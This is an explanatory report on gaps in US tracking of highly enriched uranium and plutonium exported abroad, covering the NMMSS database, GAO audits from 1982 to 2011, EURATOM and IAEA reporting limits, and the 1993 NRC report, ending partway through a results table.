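# Gaps in accounting for US-origin nuclear material abroad

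## What the United States exported and who was meant to keep track

Between 1957 and 1996 the United States exported 25.6 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU) for civilian use, according to *Highly Enriched Uranium* (2001), the Department of Energy's official history of US production and use of the material. Most of it went to Europe, Canada and Japan, and most was fuel for research reactors. Because HEU can also form the core of a nuclear weapon, the US government has spent decades trying to have some of it returned or destroyed, which requires knowing where it is. US agencies recorded the shipments as they left, but none kept a running list of what the reactors consumed, what moved on to a third country and what sat unused in storage. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked for such a list during an audit in 2010 and 2011 and did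 not get one. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), the responsible agencies had no current inventory by country, facility and quantity.

### Uranium, plutonium and research reactors

Natural uranium is 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235. Uranium-235 is the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment plants raise its share. Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more is highly enriched uranium (HEU), all of which the Department of Energy considers usable in weapons. Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent is low enriched uranium (LEU), which the department does not classify as weapons-usable.

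Plutonium forms inside reactors when uranium-238 captures neutrons. It stays in the spent fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive fission products, until someone extracts it chemically, a step called reprocessing. The separated plutonium can be used in a weapon.

Research reactors produce neutrons rather than electricity. Scientists use them to test materials, make medical isotopes and train operators. A powerful research reactor needs a lot of uranium-235 in a small core. The fuels of the 1960s held little uranium per unit of volume, so designers used uranium enriched to 90 percent or more uranium-235.

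Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 program for sharing civilian nuclear technology, led Congress to amend the Atomic Energy Act in 1954 to allow cooperation agreements with friendly countries. Those agreements were at first meant to cover only LEU exports, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Civilian HEU Reduction and Elimination Resource Collection* (2019). That changed with new high-powered reactors abroad, and HEU exports peaked in 1967 at more than 2,500 kilograms that year.

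India's 1974 nuclear test led the United States to reverse its policy. In 1978 the government started a program to develop LEU fuels that could replace HEU in existing reactors. In 1992 Congress barred HEU exports unless the reactor had no LEU fuel it could use, its operator had agreed to switch to LEU once a suitable fuel existed, and the United States was developing that fuel. The United States exported no HEU for civilian use in 1995 or 1996, but the trade did not end. Congress loosened the conditions for some countries in 2005, partly to protect the supply of a medical isotope, and in 2016 the United States and the members of the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM) agreed to exchange surplus unirradiated HEU from Europe for fresh US supplies. The 25.6-tonne total covers only the period up to September 1996, so it excludes any later exports. It also excludes HEU sent to the United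 Kingdom under a separate defense agreement.

| Country of first receipt | HEU (kg) | Uranium-235 in it (kg) | Average enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 11,273 | 7,547 | 67% |
| France | 7,665 | 5,811 | 76% |
| Canada | 2,187 | 2,026 | 93% |
| Japan | 2,054 | 1,000 | 49% |
| United Kingdom | 1,354 | 1,250 | 92% |
| All others | 1,065 | 933 | 88% |
| Total | 25,598 | 18,567 | 73% |

Germany and France took almost three quarters of the uranium. The last tonne or so went to 26 other countries, in amounts from 352 kilograms for Italy to 3 kilograms each for Colombia and the Philippines. Even small shipments can matter, because international security guidelines reserve their strictest protection for Category I material, which is at least 2 kilograms of unirradiated plutonium or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in unirradiated HEU. The fuel that the United States shipped to Iran in September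 1967 weighed 6 kilograms and contained about 5 kilograms of uranium-235, so a single delivery for one research reactor was close to the Category I threshold.

### Origin and obligation

US-origin material is material that physically left the United States. US-obligated material includes those exports and any special nuclear material (the legal term for plutonium and enriched uranium) that a partner produces abroad with US-supplied material or in a US-supplied reactor.

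If a Japanese utility buys American LEU and burns it in a power station, the United States has treaty rights over the plutonium that forms in the fuel, even though that plutonium has never been in the United States and appears on no export license. GAO reported that by 2011 tens of thousands of kilograms of such plutonium had built up in spent fuel overseas, compared with thousands of kilograms of HEU. Obligation is a legal label attached to material in accounting records. An inspector can weigh and sample a fuel element to learn how much uranium it contains, but not which government has a claim on it, so the claim becomes very hard to trace if the records are lost.

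### What the United States can demand after export

The rights come from section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, which requires a nuclear cooperation agreement before any significant nuclear export and prescribes what the agreement must contain. Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a primer for Congress, set out the present terms. The partner must guarantee that it will not use the material for explosives or any other military purpose, and that it will protect it physically. Safeguards on the material continue for as long as the partner holds it, even if the agreement lapses. The partner also needs US consent before it does any of the following:

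- retransfers the material, meaning that it passes it to another country or to an unauthorized person;
- reprocesses or further enriches it, or alters the form of HEU, plutonium or irradiated fuel;
- stores HEU or separated plutonium at a facility that the United States has not approved in advance.

Congress wrote much of this into law in 1978, more than a decade after HEU exports had peaked.

When a partner does ask for consent, the request usually goes to the Department of Energy as a "subsequent arrangement." The Secretary of Energy publishes a finding that the arrangement will not harm US security, and at least 15 days must pass before the arrangement takes effect. Reprocessing requests also involve Congress. In August 1978, in the first case under that year's law, Japan asked to send spent fuel to Britain for reprocessing. Similar requests followed until 1988, when a new agreement gave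 Japan advance consent for 30 years. Advance consent covers a whole class of shipments, so the right to approve a movement does not by itself produce a record of where the material is now.

US powers over exported material are limited in other ways. The United States has no general right to call its uranium back. The law requires a right of return only in agreements with countries that do not have nuclear weapons, and only if the partner detonates a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement. Poor security or record-keeping does not trigger it. Section 123 does not require partners to report regularly on how much material they hold, its condition and the facility where it is kept, although most agreements oblige them to provide this information on request. GAO reviewed all 27 agreements then in force and found none that gave US officials a specific right to enter a site and check its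 security, so they need permission to visit.

### Who does what

The State Department negotiates the agreements with technical help and concurrence from the Department of Energy. It also consults the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the independent regulator of civilian nuclear activity. The Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation* listed 26 in force in July 2025, covering 50 countries, Taiwan and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Another, with Saudi Arabia, should follow in December 2026, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026).

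The NRC licenses individual exports, and before issuing a license it must determine that safeguards will apply, that the recipient has adequate security and that the recipient has accepted the limits on retransfer and reprocessing. Most of the work after export falls to the Department of Energy, which handles consents for retransfer and reprocessing, leads the security visits and runs the NMMSS transaction database jointly with the NRC. These duties do not amount to tracking the material overseas, and officials from all three agencies told GAO that neither law nor policy explicitly required the United States to do so.

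EURATOM, which oversees safeguards and the peaceful use of nuclear energy across its member states, further complicates the accounting. The United States treats it as a single partner for nuclear cooperation, so a fuel element sent from a French factory to a Belgian reactor stays within one partner's jurisdiction and the transfer does not require US consent. Countries that the Department of Energy's history lists as EURATOM members received 21.1 tonnes of the HEU, more than four fifths of the total, and the department noted that large quantities of US-origin HEU had been transferred within the community. Britain has since left EURATOM and has had its own agreement with the United States since the end of 2020.

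The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, inspects the material that countries declare to it. The Department of Energy left transfers between foreign countries out of its history of HEU on the grounds that they were the IAEA's responsibility. But IAEA and US officials told GAO that inspectors do not sort the material they verify by country of origin or by obligation. The agency also keeps its findings confidential unless the parties agree to share them. It could verify all of a country's declared stock and still be unable to tell the United States how much of it was American.

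### Accounting, safeguards and physical protection

Much of the disagreement over this material arises because people use evidence about one question to answer another. For example, a research institute might have 10 kilograms of fresh highly enriched uranium (HEU) fuel in a storeroom.

Nuclear material accounting checks whether the material on record is actually present. The operator keeps a book inventory, which is the opening stock plus receipts minus removals, and periodically compares it with a physical inventory, taken by finding, weighing and sampling the material on site. Where uranium is processed in bulk, the two rarely match exactly because measurements contain errors, some uranium leaves in the waste, and some sticks to the insides of ducts and equipment. American plants had full access to their own buildings, yet they accumulated an apparent loss of 3.2 tonnes of uranium-235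 in highly enriched uranium (HEU) between 1945 and 1996. That loss does not prove theft, but it indicates how much precision to expect from records of uranium held in other countries.

Safeguards address a different worry, that the government in charge of the institute might take the fuel for a bomb. The IAEA uses accounting to check the country's declarations against what its inspectors see. This is one reason people confuse accounting with safeguards, but the IAEA is judging the conduct of a state. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept these inspections. France and the United Kingdom, which together were the first recipients of about 9 tonnes of the HEU, do not have that obligation, though their cooperation agreements with the United States still call for safeguards on the material supplied.

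Physical protection means using guards, locks and alarms to stop thieves, terrorists and dishonest employees. Governments treat it as a national responsibility. The IAEA publishes guidelines for it, including the Category I threshold, but its safeguards inspectors' job is to verify quantities of nuclear material.

An institute's accounting, its physical security, IAEA safeguards and US tracking can each be in good order while the others are not. An institute that holds 10 kilograms of US material may keep perfect records but have a flimsy storeroom door. It may also have an excellent door and satisfy the IAEA while no one in Washington knows that the material exists. Officials told GAO that IAEA safeguards gave them a level of assurance about US material. That is reasonable as far as diversion by states is concerned, but it does not provide a list of the sites that hold the material.

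### What a removal program has to find out

A removal program works from a list of sites. The main American program was the Global Threat Reduction Initiative (GTRI), which the Department of Energy ran from 2004 to 2015 to secure or remove vulnerable nuclear material at civilian sites. Its planners had to know how much material was left at each site, after subtracting what the reactors had consumed and what the operators had already sent back. With only a national total, they would not have known where to send shipping casks.

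The form of the material matters nearly as much as the quantity. Fresh HEU fuel is only weakly radioactive, which makes it easy to ship and steal, whereas spent fuel needs heavy shielding and a plant equipped to receive it. Some fuel exported as HEU has since burned down to below 20 percent uranium-235 and is now LEU.

The US right to have the material returned is so narrow that a removal normally depends on the holder's agreement. GTRI also needed an approved disposition pathway, meaning a facility and a process that could accept the material and store or eliminate it. GTRI officials told GAO that the United States had no such pathway for much of the HEU fuel from reactors in Germany, France and Japan.

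## What the US export record contains and what it leaves out

The official US record of nuclear exports is the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System (NMMSS). *Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System (NMMSS)*, by Jacobsen, Matthews and colleagues, traces it to a paper-based system from 1948 that the government began to automate in 1964. It covers material inside the United States as well as exports. About 420 companies, universities, laboratories and weapons plants report to it, and it processes around a million transaction records a year, according to GAO's *Nuclear Material* (2016).

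NMMSS records transactions, which are changes to what a facility holds, such as shipments. US facilities also report their physical inventories, which staff can check against the transactions. For foreign facilities, NMMSS has records of exports from the United States, returns and some transfers between foreign countries, but it usually receives no physical inventory.

### How a shipment enters the record

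Transactions reach NMMSS on a standard form, Form 741. Under NRC's *Instructions for Completing Nuclear Material Transaction Reports*, a US licensee must file one whenever it ships, receives or otherwise adjusts its stock by 1 gram or more of uranium-235, uranium-233 or plutonium. The shipper files by the end of the next working day and the receiver within 10 days of the material's arrival. The main fields are:

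- codes for the shipping and receiving facilities, and the dates of shipment and receipt;
- the export or import license number;
- the type of material, a name for the batch and the number of items in it;
- the weight of the element and of the isotope that matters, for example the uranium and the uranium-235 in it;
- any country that holds an obligation on the material, and how much of the material it covers.

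When both parties are in the United States, the receiver either accepts the shipper's weights or takes its own measurements and reports those. If the two sets of figures differ by a statistically significant amount, the licensees have to find out why.

Exports get a weaker check because the foreign recipient does not file the form. NMMSS fills in the receiver's half with the shipper's figures, and the US shipper reports the recipient's own values only if a significant difference has been found. Both halves of an export record therefore usually rest on one party's measurements.

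The difference grows after delivery. US reactor operators must report burnup, decay and newly produced plutonium to NMMSS by their next physical inventory, but foreign operators using American fuel send it no such reports.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, the United States exports fuel containing 10 kilograms of uranium-235 to country A. Country A later returns 4 kilograms and passes 3 kilograms to country B without telling the United States. Country A's reactor burns up 1 kilogram, and the other 2 kilograms stay in storage. NMMSS records only the export and the return.

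| | Balance from the US record (kg) | Actual position (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Back in the United States | 4 | 4 |
| In country A | 6 | 2 |
| In country B | 0 | 3 |
| Burned up | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

Both entries in the record are correct, but the balance for country A is three times what A holds. The missing burnup report makes the total abroad too high, at 6 kilograms instead of 5. The unrecorded retransfer does not affect that total, but it leaves 3 kilograms listed under A that are in B. A removal team would arrive in A with casks for 6 kilograms and find 2, and it would have no reason to visit B. If A and B both belonged to EURATOM, a single figure for the community would be wrong by only 1 kilogram, but it would not help the team choose a site.

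Burnup can also leave uranium on the record that no longer exists. Suppose country A burns half of the 10 kilograms and returns all the spent fuel to the United States. The record would show 10 kilograms exported and 5 returned. Unless someone entered the burnup, the record would list the other 5 kilograms in country A indefinitely, even though the country no longer had any American uranium.

### The 1982 audit

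In 1981 Senator Gary Hart asked the General Accounting Office (GAO) to examine how well the United States could account for the HEU it had exported. His letter quoted NRC commissioner Victor Gilinsky: "To my knowledge, nobody keeps track of this material in a serious way." GAO's *Obstacles To U.S. Ability To Control And Track Weapons-Grade Uranium Supplied Abroad* (1982) described the tracking system as "incomplete and inaccurate."

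The data were weakest for exports made before 1968. When the government began using its computerized system that year, it entered all earlier exports as a summary total instead of shipment by shipment, so the system did not show the 1967 peak in HEU exports separately. Staff were trying to reconstruct the individual shipments, but many of the documents were loose sheets with little information on them, and others were missing.

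The United States once routinely received some of the information that NMMSS lacked. From 1955 to 1974, while it was leasing out nuclear material, it received burnup reports and added them to the central system. By 1982 the department no longer adjusted the records for burnup, even though other government systems held burnup data.

One of those systems was at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, which was developing LEU fuels and kept records of how much HEU foreign research reactors had in stock. Officials in the two programs knew little about each other's work, and one who dealt with the Argonne records said he would gladly have shared them but nobody had asked. Department officials told GAO they were reluctant to check NMMSS against data that came from foreign operators, lacked detail, or covered current stocks and licensed amounts instead of total shipments. That objection is fair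 if the aim is to verify an export total, but NMMSS had no data on current stocks.

GAO then requested a printout of HEU supplied abroad and received it a month later. The printout showed that the United States had supplied about 13,000 kilograms, net of returns, to countries without nuclear weapons. The IAEA had only about 11,000 kilograms under safeguards in those countries. GAO expected the IAEA's figure to be larger, because all the American material had to be under safeguards and the IAEA was also counting HEU from other suppliers. Department officials could not explain the gap.

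Burnup may account for much of the discrepancy. A balance of exports minus returns still includes uranium that reactors have consumed, and an Argonne official told GAO that average burnup could be as high as 50 percent over the life of the fuel. Transfers from West Germany to France would also have widened the gap, because the comparison excluded France as a country with nuclear weapons. The discrepancy is therefore good evidence that the printout did not list what those countries held, but it does little to suggest that 2,000 kilograms had been lost or stolen.

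Other oddities looked more like clerical errors. The printout listed 246 accounts in countries where the IAEA safeguarded 175 research reactors and a few fuel plants. Some enrichment percentages were arithmetically wrong. Many quantities were negative. Officials assumed these were adjustments but did not know what for.

The figures for returned fuel were also unreliable, so any balance of exports minus returns was uncertain in both of its terms. The return figures did not match those of the US plants that had received the fuel, so GAO asked the Savannah River Plant in South Carolina to recheck its records. Staff there reviewed more than 2,000 transactions and found that the NMMSS data on HEU included other materials, that each set of records omitted some shipments, and that NMMSS sometimes had the sender's estimate where Savannah River had a more accurate measurement.

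By then the government had four systems with data on exported HEU. NMMSS recorded shipments, an NRC system recorded the amounts licensed for export, and Argonne recorded stocks at reactors. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was starting work on a database of worldwide HEU flows and stockpiles. GAO recommended that the department and the NRC consolidate the information. The department agreed to look into closer integration. It expected the NMMSS data to be acceptably accurate after a check against other US records, which was due to finish that year.

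### The audits of 1985 to 1996

GAO's *U.S. Nuclear Materials Information System Can Improve Service to Its User Agencies* (1985) called NMMSS a "computerized transaction file" and reported that some of its users still did not trust the data. The auditors found numerous errors in the international records, which they attributed to wrong entries and missing documents. They recommended a long-range plan, an interagency steering committee and completion of a new database management system. GAO recorded that the department had done all of this by the spring of 1986. These changes improved management and computing but did not require any foreign holder to report more.

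In December 1994, nearly two years after the agencies had tried to locate exported HEU for a report to Congress, GAO published another audit. Users had become more content, and those GAO interviewed were generally or very satisfied with the data's accuracy and completeness, but the gaps abroad remained. NMMSS had information on the condition of US material in only three countries, Sweden, Australia and Canada, because the department compared records with them every year. In 1990, one such comparison with a foreign country had revealed several transactions, including retransfers of LEU, that nobody had reported to the United States. Staff added them to the database without marking them as late additions, so GAO could not tell how many other entries had been added this way.

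Japan was the starkest case. NMMSS recorded that Japan had produced 20.3 tonnes of plutonium from US-supplied material between 1978 and 1992, but Japan's own records showed 58.7 tonnes. The official working on the comparison gave two main reasons. Japan met its reporting requirements, but these covered only plutonium that it sent abroad for reprocessing, so plutonium that stayed in Japan never entered the US record. The database was also at fault, because the department had not adapted NMMSS to accept the special quarterly reports introduced by a 1988 agreement.

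The department was meanwhile replacing NMMSS, which ran on a mainframe and used old code that was hard to modify. It decided to reproduce the existing functions on personal computers, and GAO pointed out that the new version would have the same gaps. Most members of the users' steering committee did not learn of the plan until months after work had begun.

GAO's *Department of Energy* (1995) was much harsher. The subcontractor could not produce specifications or test results, and Livermore's technical advisers could say only that the program had between 10,000 and 100,000 lines of code. The department intended to test 87 of about 500 types of report and had dropped a plan to run the old and new systems side by side for two months. GAO urged the Secretary of Energy to end the project immediately and keep the old system running in the meantime.

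The department refused. It argued that it was converting an existing system to a modern programming language, which needed less planning than building a new one, and that delay would not be cost-effective. It switched over on September 1, 1995. That December, the Livermore advisers warned of a high probability of failure and recommended against accepting the system as delivered. GAO noted that Livermore formally accepted it in March 1997, after it had been the official US record for 18 months. Later audits do not describe the failure that GAO and the advisers had feared.

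The last audit of this period concerned Europe. In February 1996, while the Senate was considering a new cooperation agreement with EURATOM, GAO testified that the agreement would not require reports when US material moved from one member country to another. The State Department was negotiating an annual report from EURATOM, but it would give the total amount of US-origin material in the community without a breakdown by country or facility.

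GAO also told the Senate that the NRC's licensing database, the Commerce Department's trade statistics and NMMSS gave different figures for how much nuclear material had left the United States. For example, the trade statistics listed plutonium sales to Denmark, Greece and Portugal. The NRC had no plutonium licenses for Greece or Portugal, and its only one for Denmark was for 5 grams. NRC officials doubted that the sales had taken place. This casts more doubt on the trade statistics than on NMMSS. Licensing data will differ from shipping data anyway, because a license shows what an exporter is allowed to send, which may not match what it sends.

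### What NMMSS staff said in 2011

NMMSS officials told GAO during its 2010–2011 audit that the database was an accurate record of exports but that nobody should use it to estimate current inventories. GAO also judged the data reliable enough to account for exports. Yet officials in the department's nonproliferation office said they used NMMSS to find out how much material other countries held.

NMMSS staff thought GTRI, the removal program, had good data on locations and that someone should reconcile it with the NMMSS data. GTRI replied that it could report only on material it was scheduled to return and was not responsible for keeping an inventory. A longtime contract employee had tried to combine the various lists and concluded it was impossible.

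The table sets out what NMMSS would need in order to serve as an inventory, based on GAO's findings from 1982 to 2011.

| Missing information | Why NMMSS lacks it | Effect on a balance of exports minus returns |
|---|---|---|
| Current facility | Partners need not report moves between sites in a country or, within EURATOM, between countries | Material stays listed under an earlier recipient |
| Irradiation | Foreign operators do not tell NMMSS when they load fuel into a reactor | Fresh fuel looks the same as spent fuel |
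| Burnup | Routine reports belonged to the leasing program, which ended in 1974 | The balance includes uranium that no longer exists |
| Reprocessing | US consent may cover it in advance, and NMMSS does not record the material's later form | A fuel element stays on the books after a plant has dissolved it |
| Unreported retransfers | NMMSS depends on partners and other US offices to pass on notices | The balance names the wrong country |

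NMMSS officials told GAO that the system could already store foreign inventories if someone reported them regularly, so better software would not fill these gaps. In practice, a US embassy might receive written notice of a transfer, which the State Department then forwarded to the Department of Energy. GAO suggested that Congress consider directing the agencies to compile an inventory. It is also possible to estimate the missing quantities, as the NRC did for research reactor uranium in 2014.

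### Obligations that move without the material

The obligation recorded on Form 741 can change while the uranium stays where it is. Facilities in the United States may swap the obligations on their material, which is called an obligation exchange. Suppose plant A has 100 kilograms of LEU under a Canadian obligation and plant B has 100 kilograms under no obligation. If they exchange obligations on 40 kilograms, plant A then has 60 kilograms under the Canadian obligation and 40 under none, while plant B has 40 under the Canadian obligation and 60 under none. Both plants report the exchange to NMMSS, using codes for a transfer of obligation with no physical movement.

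GAO counted 817 exchanges between October 2003 and November 2015, nearly all of them by commercial companies. Utilities often order fuel years ahead and specify which obligations it may carry, and an exchange lets a supplier meet the order without the cost and risk of trucking uranium between plants. Exchanges also simplify the bookkeeping, because the same uranium can acquire several obligations. Uranium mined in Australia, converted in Canada, enriched in Europe and made into fuel in Japan may end up with four obligations.

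These exchanges involved foreign claims on material inside the United States, and 99 percent concerned LEU or natural uranium. NRC guidance restricts them to uranium enriched to 5 percent or less. They are therefore not evidence that foreign reactors have exchanged US obligations on HEU. An inventory of US-obligated material still needs separate entries for the material at a site and the obligations on it, because obligations can change without any material moving.

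A facility can even transfer more obligations than it holds, which leaves it with a negative obligation balance. A physical stock could never be negative. GAO compared the practice to writing a check in the expectation that a deposit will arrive before anyone cashes it. Department officials identified 17 US facilities that had carried negative balances. They said six had promised customers particular obligations before obtaining them, and they attributed the balances at the other 11 to reporting delays of a few days.

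At one of those 11, however, the negative balance lasted from February 2006 to August 2007. The facility had assigned too many obligations to its outgoing shipments, and the error remained through three rounds of reconciliation with NMMSS until an exchange with another plant corrected it. This was in the part of the system with the best data, where both parties file reports and staff compare the books with a physical inventory at least once a year. Department officials said that no negative balance had remained after a reconciliation since 2010. GAO could not confirm this, because NMMSS data included later revisions to the original entries.

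## Asking the holders: partner reports and the 1993 attempt

The governments and operators that hold American material already have most of the information that NMMSS lacks. A reactor operator records when fuel goes into the core, how much uranium-235 it consumes and where it goes afterwards. The national authority collects those records for its own purposes and for the IAEA. The United States usually had the right to ask these holders for information that could fill many of the gaps in its export record, but it rarely did.

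### Reports on request

According to GAO, 23 of the 27 cooperation agreements in force in 2011 required the partner to report its inventory on request or to authorize the IAEA to report it. The exceptions were three agreements from before 1978 and the agreement with China, which only required the two governments to exchange views on their accounting systems. Most agreements also required each partner to keep a material accounting system that met IAEA standards, so a partner that received a request should have had figures to send.

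Officials from the Department of Energy and the NRC told GAO that, apart from annual arrangements with five partners, the United States had not regularly requested this information from all its partners. They pointed instead to the written assurances that partners give before each transfer. These are diplomatic notes in which the recipient government promises to treat the material as the agreement requires. The promise is binding, but it can't be used to find out which building the fuel is in 20 years later.

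One reason for the lack of requests is that no policy called for them. In 2002 the department's inspector general raised concerns about the tracking of sealed sources, which are small packages of nuclear or radioactive material used mainly to calibrate instruments. An official of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the department's work on nuclear weapons and nonproliferation, replied that knowing the location and condition of US material was a good idea, but that "it is not the current policy of the U.S. government."

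In 2011, GAO recommended that the State Department take the lead in establishing inventories with partners. The State Department replied that this was the Department of Energy's responsibility. GAO answered that the State Department leads the negotiations in which partners would have to agree to report.

Department of Energy officials said that systematic tracking would require the United States to renegotiate its agreements. That objection is reasonable for a standing annual report on every facility, because GAO did not find that the existing clauses guaranteed that much detail. But officials from all three agencies acknowledged that the new terms could go into an administrative arrangement under the agreement. A one-time request for a country's total stock of US-obligated HEU should not have required new terms from the 23.

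### How an annual reconciliation works

The five annual arrangements are reconciliations, in which two governments compare their records of the same material and explain or correct the differences. The Department of Energy generally leads for the United States, and officials negotiate the terms after the cooperation agreement is concluded.

Country A, the hypothetical importer in the previous section, had passed some of its uranium-235 to country B without telling the United States. If it had an annual arrangement, the two sets of books would look like this before anyone corrected them:

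| Entry | US record (kg) | Country A's record (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Received from the United States | 10 | 10 |
| Returned to the United States | −4 | −4 |
| Sent to country B | no entry | −3 |
| Burned up | no entry | −1 |
| Balance in country A | 6 | 2 |

The work would then proceed roughly as follows:

1. The two governments exchange their balances for the same date and find a difference of 4 kilograms.
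2. Staff go through the transactions behind each balance and look for entries that only one side has. They find the transfer and the burnup.
3. Country A supplies its shipping papers and reactor data so that both sides can decide which record is right.
4. The United States corrects its record, and the agreed balance of 2 kilograms becomes the starting point for the next year.

The comparison has led to corrections in the inventory and revealed that country A moved American uranium without asking for consent. GAO considered it important to detect such transfers. Without knowing what its partners hold, the United States cannot tell whether they are sending it all the notices and requests they should.

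The first reconciliation with a country usually takes the most work. A department official told GAO in 1994 that a first reconciliation might add many transactions to NMMSS, whereas later ones added few. Japan's first comparison was an extreme example, with US and Japanese plutonium figures differing by 38 tonnes. Department officials also compare individual transactions with certain partners during the year, which settles some discrepancies before the annual exchange.

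A reconciliation compares two sets of records, so even a completed one is only as reliable as the measurements and physical inventories behind them. If the American shipper had overstated the weight of the fuel and country A had copied that figure into its own books, the two records would agree on the wrong amount. If a thief had taken fuel from country A's storeroom, the books would still match until the operator next checked its stock.

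The results can also be years out of date. In December 1994 the United States had fully reconciled its records with Australia's through 1993 and Canada's through 1991, but with Sweden's only through 1987. The department said it had also finished the work for Sweden and Canada through 1992, apart from minor differences. The delay might not matter much for checking an export total, but a removal team could find that a reactor had since burned or returned its fuel.

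GAO and the NRC gave conflicting accounts of what happened to the results. GAO wrote in 2011 that each side adjusted its records where necessary to reflect the material's current status. The NRC replied that year that the reconciliations covered only national totals and did not distinguish irradiated from unirradiated material, and that no one entered a foreign government's declared holdings in NMMSS as a result.

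The accounts may be partly compatible, because staff could add a missing transfer to NMMSS without recording the total stock that the partner declared. But the NRC's description does not fit GAO's finding that one partner exchanged figures for each facility. A search of NMMSS might not retrieve the partners' own statements, so anyone planning to use it for an inventory would need to ask where those statements are kept.

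### Sixty-nine pages for Japan and one for EURATOM

As of February 2011, the United States exchanged annual balances with five partners. Only one partner's exchange included the inventory at each facility. GAO did not name that partner, but its account suggests it was Japan. A 2010 department presentation for NMMSS users compared the report for Japan, at 69 pages, with the report for EURATOM, at one page.

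The single page gave only a cumulative total for all 27 countries then in EURATOM, so a planner could not tell how much material was in Germany and how much in France. The figures for Japan were broken down by facility, which let a planner begin a list of sites to visit.

Department and NRC officials told GAO that the United States might not have accurate information on what its 21 other partners held. But the number of partners is a poor guide to the size of the problem, because EURATOM countries and Japan were the first recipients of about 23 of the 25.6 tonnes of HEU in the department's export history. If both were among the five, as the comparison suggests, the annual exchanges already covered most of the exported HEU by weight; even so, the United States lacked a breakdown by country and site for most of it.

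Some of the detail disappeared as EURATOM grew. In 1994 Sweden had its own annual reconciliation with the United States. Spain and Portugal were members of EURATOM but still had their own older agreements, so most of the community's exemptions from reporting did not apply to them. Sweden joined EURATOM in 1995, and by 2011 none of the 27 members had a separate cooperation agreement in force. Unless the department kept another way to get separate figures, material in these three countries would have become part of the community's single total.

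The count of five is also old, and Britain has since left EURATOM and become a separate partner. NNSA now lists managing peaceful-use obligations and reconciling inventories at American commercial and government sites among the services NMMSS provides, but this does not show how many foreign governments exchange balances each year.

GAO recommended in 2011 that the United States establish a baseline inventory of weapons-usable material with each partner that did not already have an annual reconciliation, and then reconcile it every year by facility. For partners that already had one, GAO wanted facility-level reports where possible. The agencies disagreed, citing cost and the likelihood that partners would ask for the same information in return. Four years later, GAO found that the agencies had still not completed an inventory of US plutonium overseas.

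### What Australia does

Officials from several leading nuclear exporters and importers told GAO that their governments had negotiated annual reconciliations with all their other partners, so that both sides would agree on how much material each held for the other.

Australia was GAO's main example. It provided about 13 percent of the world's annual uranium supply. Every year it reconciled its records with each partner, and its government reported to Parliament on the location and disposition of all Australian nuclear material. NRC officials told GAO that Australia's reporting requirements were among the strictest.

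The Australian example is good evidence that a major exporter can persuade all its customers to report. But GAO did not say that Australia received figures for individual facilities, and NNSA and the NRC read GAO's interviews with foreign officials as support for accounting at the national level. The example is therefore stronger support for extending annual reconciliations to every partner than for demanding a list of sites from each one.

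### Why IAEA records could not fill the gap

IAEA inspectors collect information that is much closer to a list of sites than anything in NMMSS. But they do not sort material by origin or obligation, and the agency keeps countries' information confidential unless the parties agree to share it.

Confidentiality might be easier to overcome. The reporting clause in most US agreements lets a partner authorize the IAEA to supply inventory information on the partner's behalf. If Washington requested the figures and the partner gave that authorization, the IAEA could send them without breaking its rules.

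The figures would still cover material from every supplier. If a country declared 100 kilograms of HEU, the United States would know only that no more than 100 kilograms of US-obligated HEU should be there. The total would be a good substitute for an American inventory only if all the country's HEU carried a US obligation. GAO used the totals as a ceiling in its 1982 comparison of IAEA and NMMSS data.

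Officials told GAO that the IAEA might notice discrepancies when it periodically reviewed countries' shipping records. These reviews could reveal that two governments had reported different amounts for the same shipment, but the United States would not necessarily hear about it. The IAEA's figures are also less complete for France and the United Kingdom, which do not have to place all their civilian material under inspection.

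The American agencies had more confidence in IAEA data than GAO did. The State Department said that safeguards declarations, export license applications and visits to foreign sites gave it enough data to confirm the quantities of US-obligated material in other countries. The NRC argued that safeguards kept track of where nuclear material was, including material from the United States. For spent fuel from power reactors, for example, the NRC considered it enough to know that the fuel had been irradiated and was stored under IAEA safeguards.

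That standard is reasonable for spent power reactor fuel but much less convincing for fresh HEU. The NRC itself wrote that knowing inventories was very important for HEU and separated plutonium. The State Department's assurance is also hard to reconcile with the agencies' failure to give GAO an inventory when it asked several of their offices for one.

### The 1992 mandate

Congress had already ordered the agencies to find out where the HEU was. The order was part of the Energy Policy Act of October 1992, the law that restricted further HEU exports. Argonne National Laboratory's *"Schumer Amendment" to the Energy Policy Act of 1992* reproduces the relevant section, named after Charles Schumer, then a member of the House of Representatives. It gave the chairman of the NRC 90 days to consult other agencies and report on the HEU that the United States had already exported. The report was to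 cover:

- the location of the material;
- whether it was irradiated;
- whether the recipient had used it for the purpose stated in the export license;
- whether the recipient had used it for something else and, if so, whether the NRC had explicitly approved that use.

An export license stated the fuel's intended use, and the NRC could check its files for any later approvals, but it depended on the holder to learn the fuel's present location, condition and actual use.

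Congress also anticipated the problem with EURATOM. It told the NRC to cover, as far as possible, both exports to the community and later transfers among its members, regardless of how much control the United States had over those transfers. For the transfers, the NRC would have needed information from EURATOM or its members, but the law could not hold foreign governments to the deadline it set for the NRC.

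### The January 1993 report

The NRC submitted its report in January 1993. According to GAO, the NRC told Congress that 90 days was too short to reconcile the available American data with every foreign holder's records. It estimated that a thorough reconciliation that also established how recipients had used the uranium could take several more months, assuming EURATOM agreed to take part.

Congress instead received balances that the NRC estimated from transfers, receipts and other adjustments reported to NMMSS and other American agencies. The NRC wrote that these balances should match the inventories partners reported, but it did not publish a comparison or explain any differences.

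GAO later worked out the results from other documents associated with the report. The agencies had estimated that about 17,500 kilograms of American HEU remained abroad in January 1993, although GAO also described this figure as the amount exported. They had verified the location of 1,160 kilograms, or 6.6 percent, but could not confirm the location of the remaining 16,340 kilograms.

| Result of the comparison | Cases | What it establishes |
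|---|---|---|
| The NRC's estimate matched the partner's | 22 | The two governments' figures agreed |
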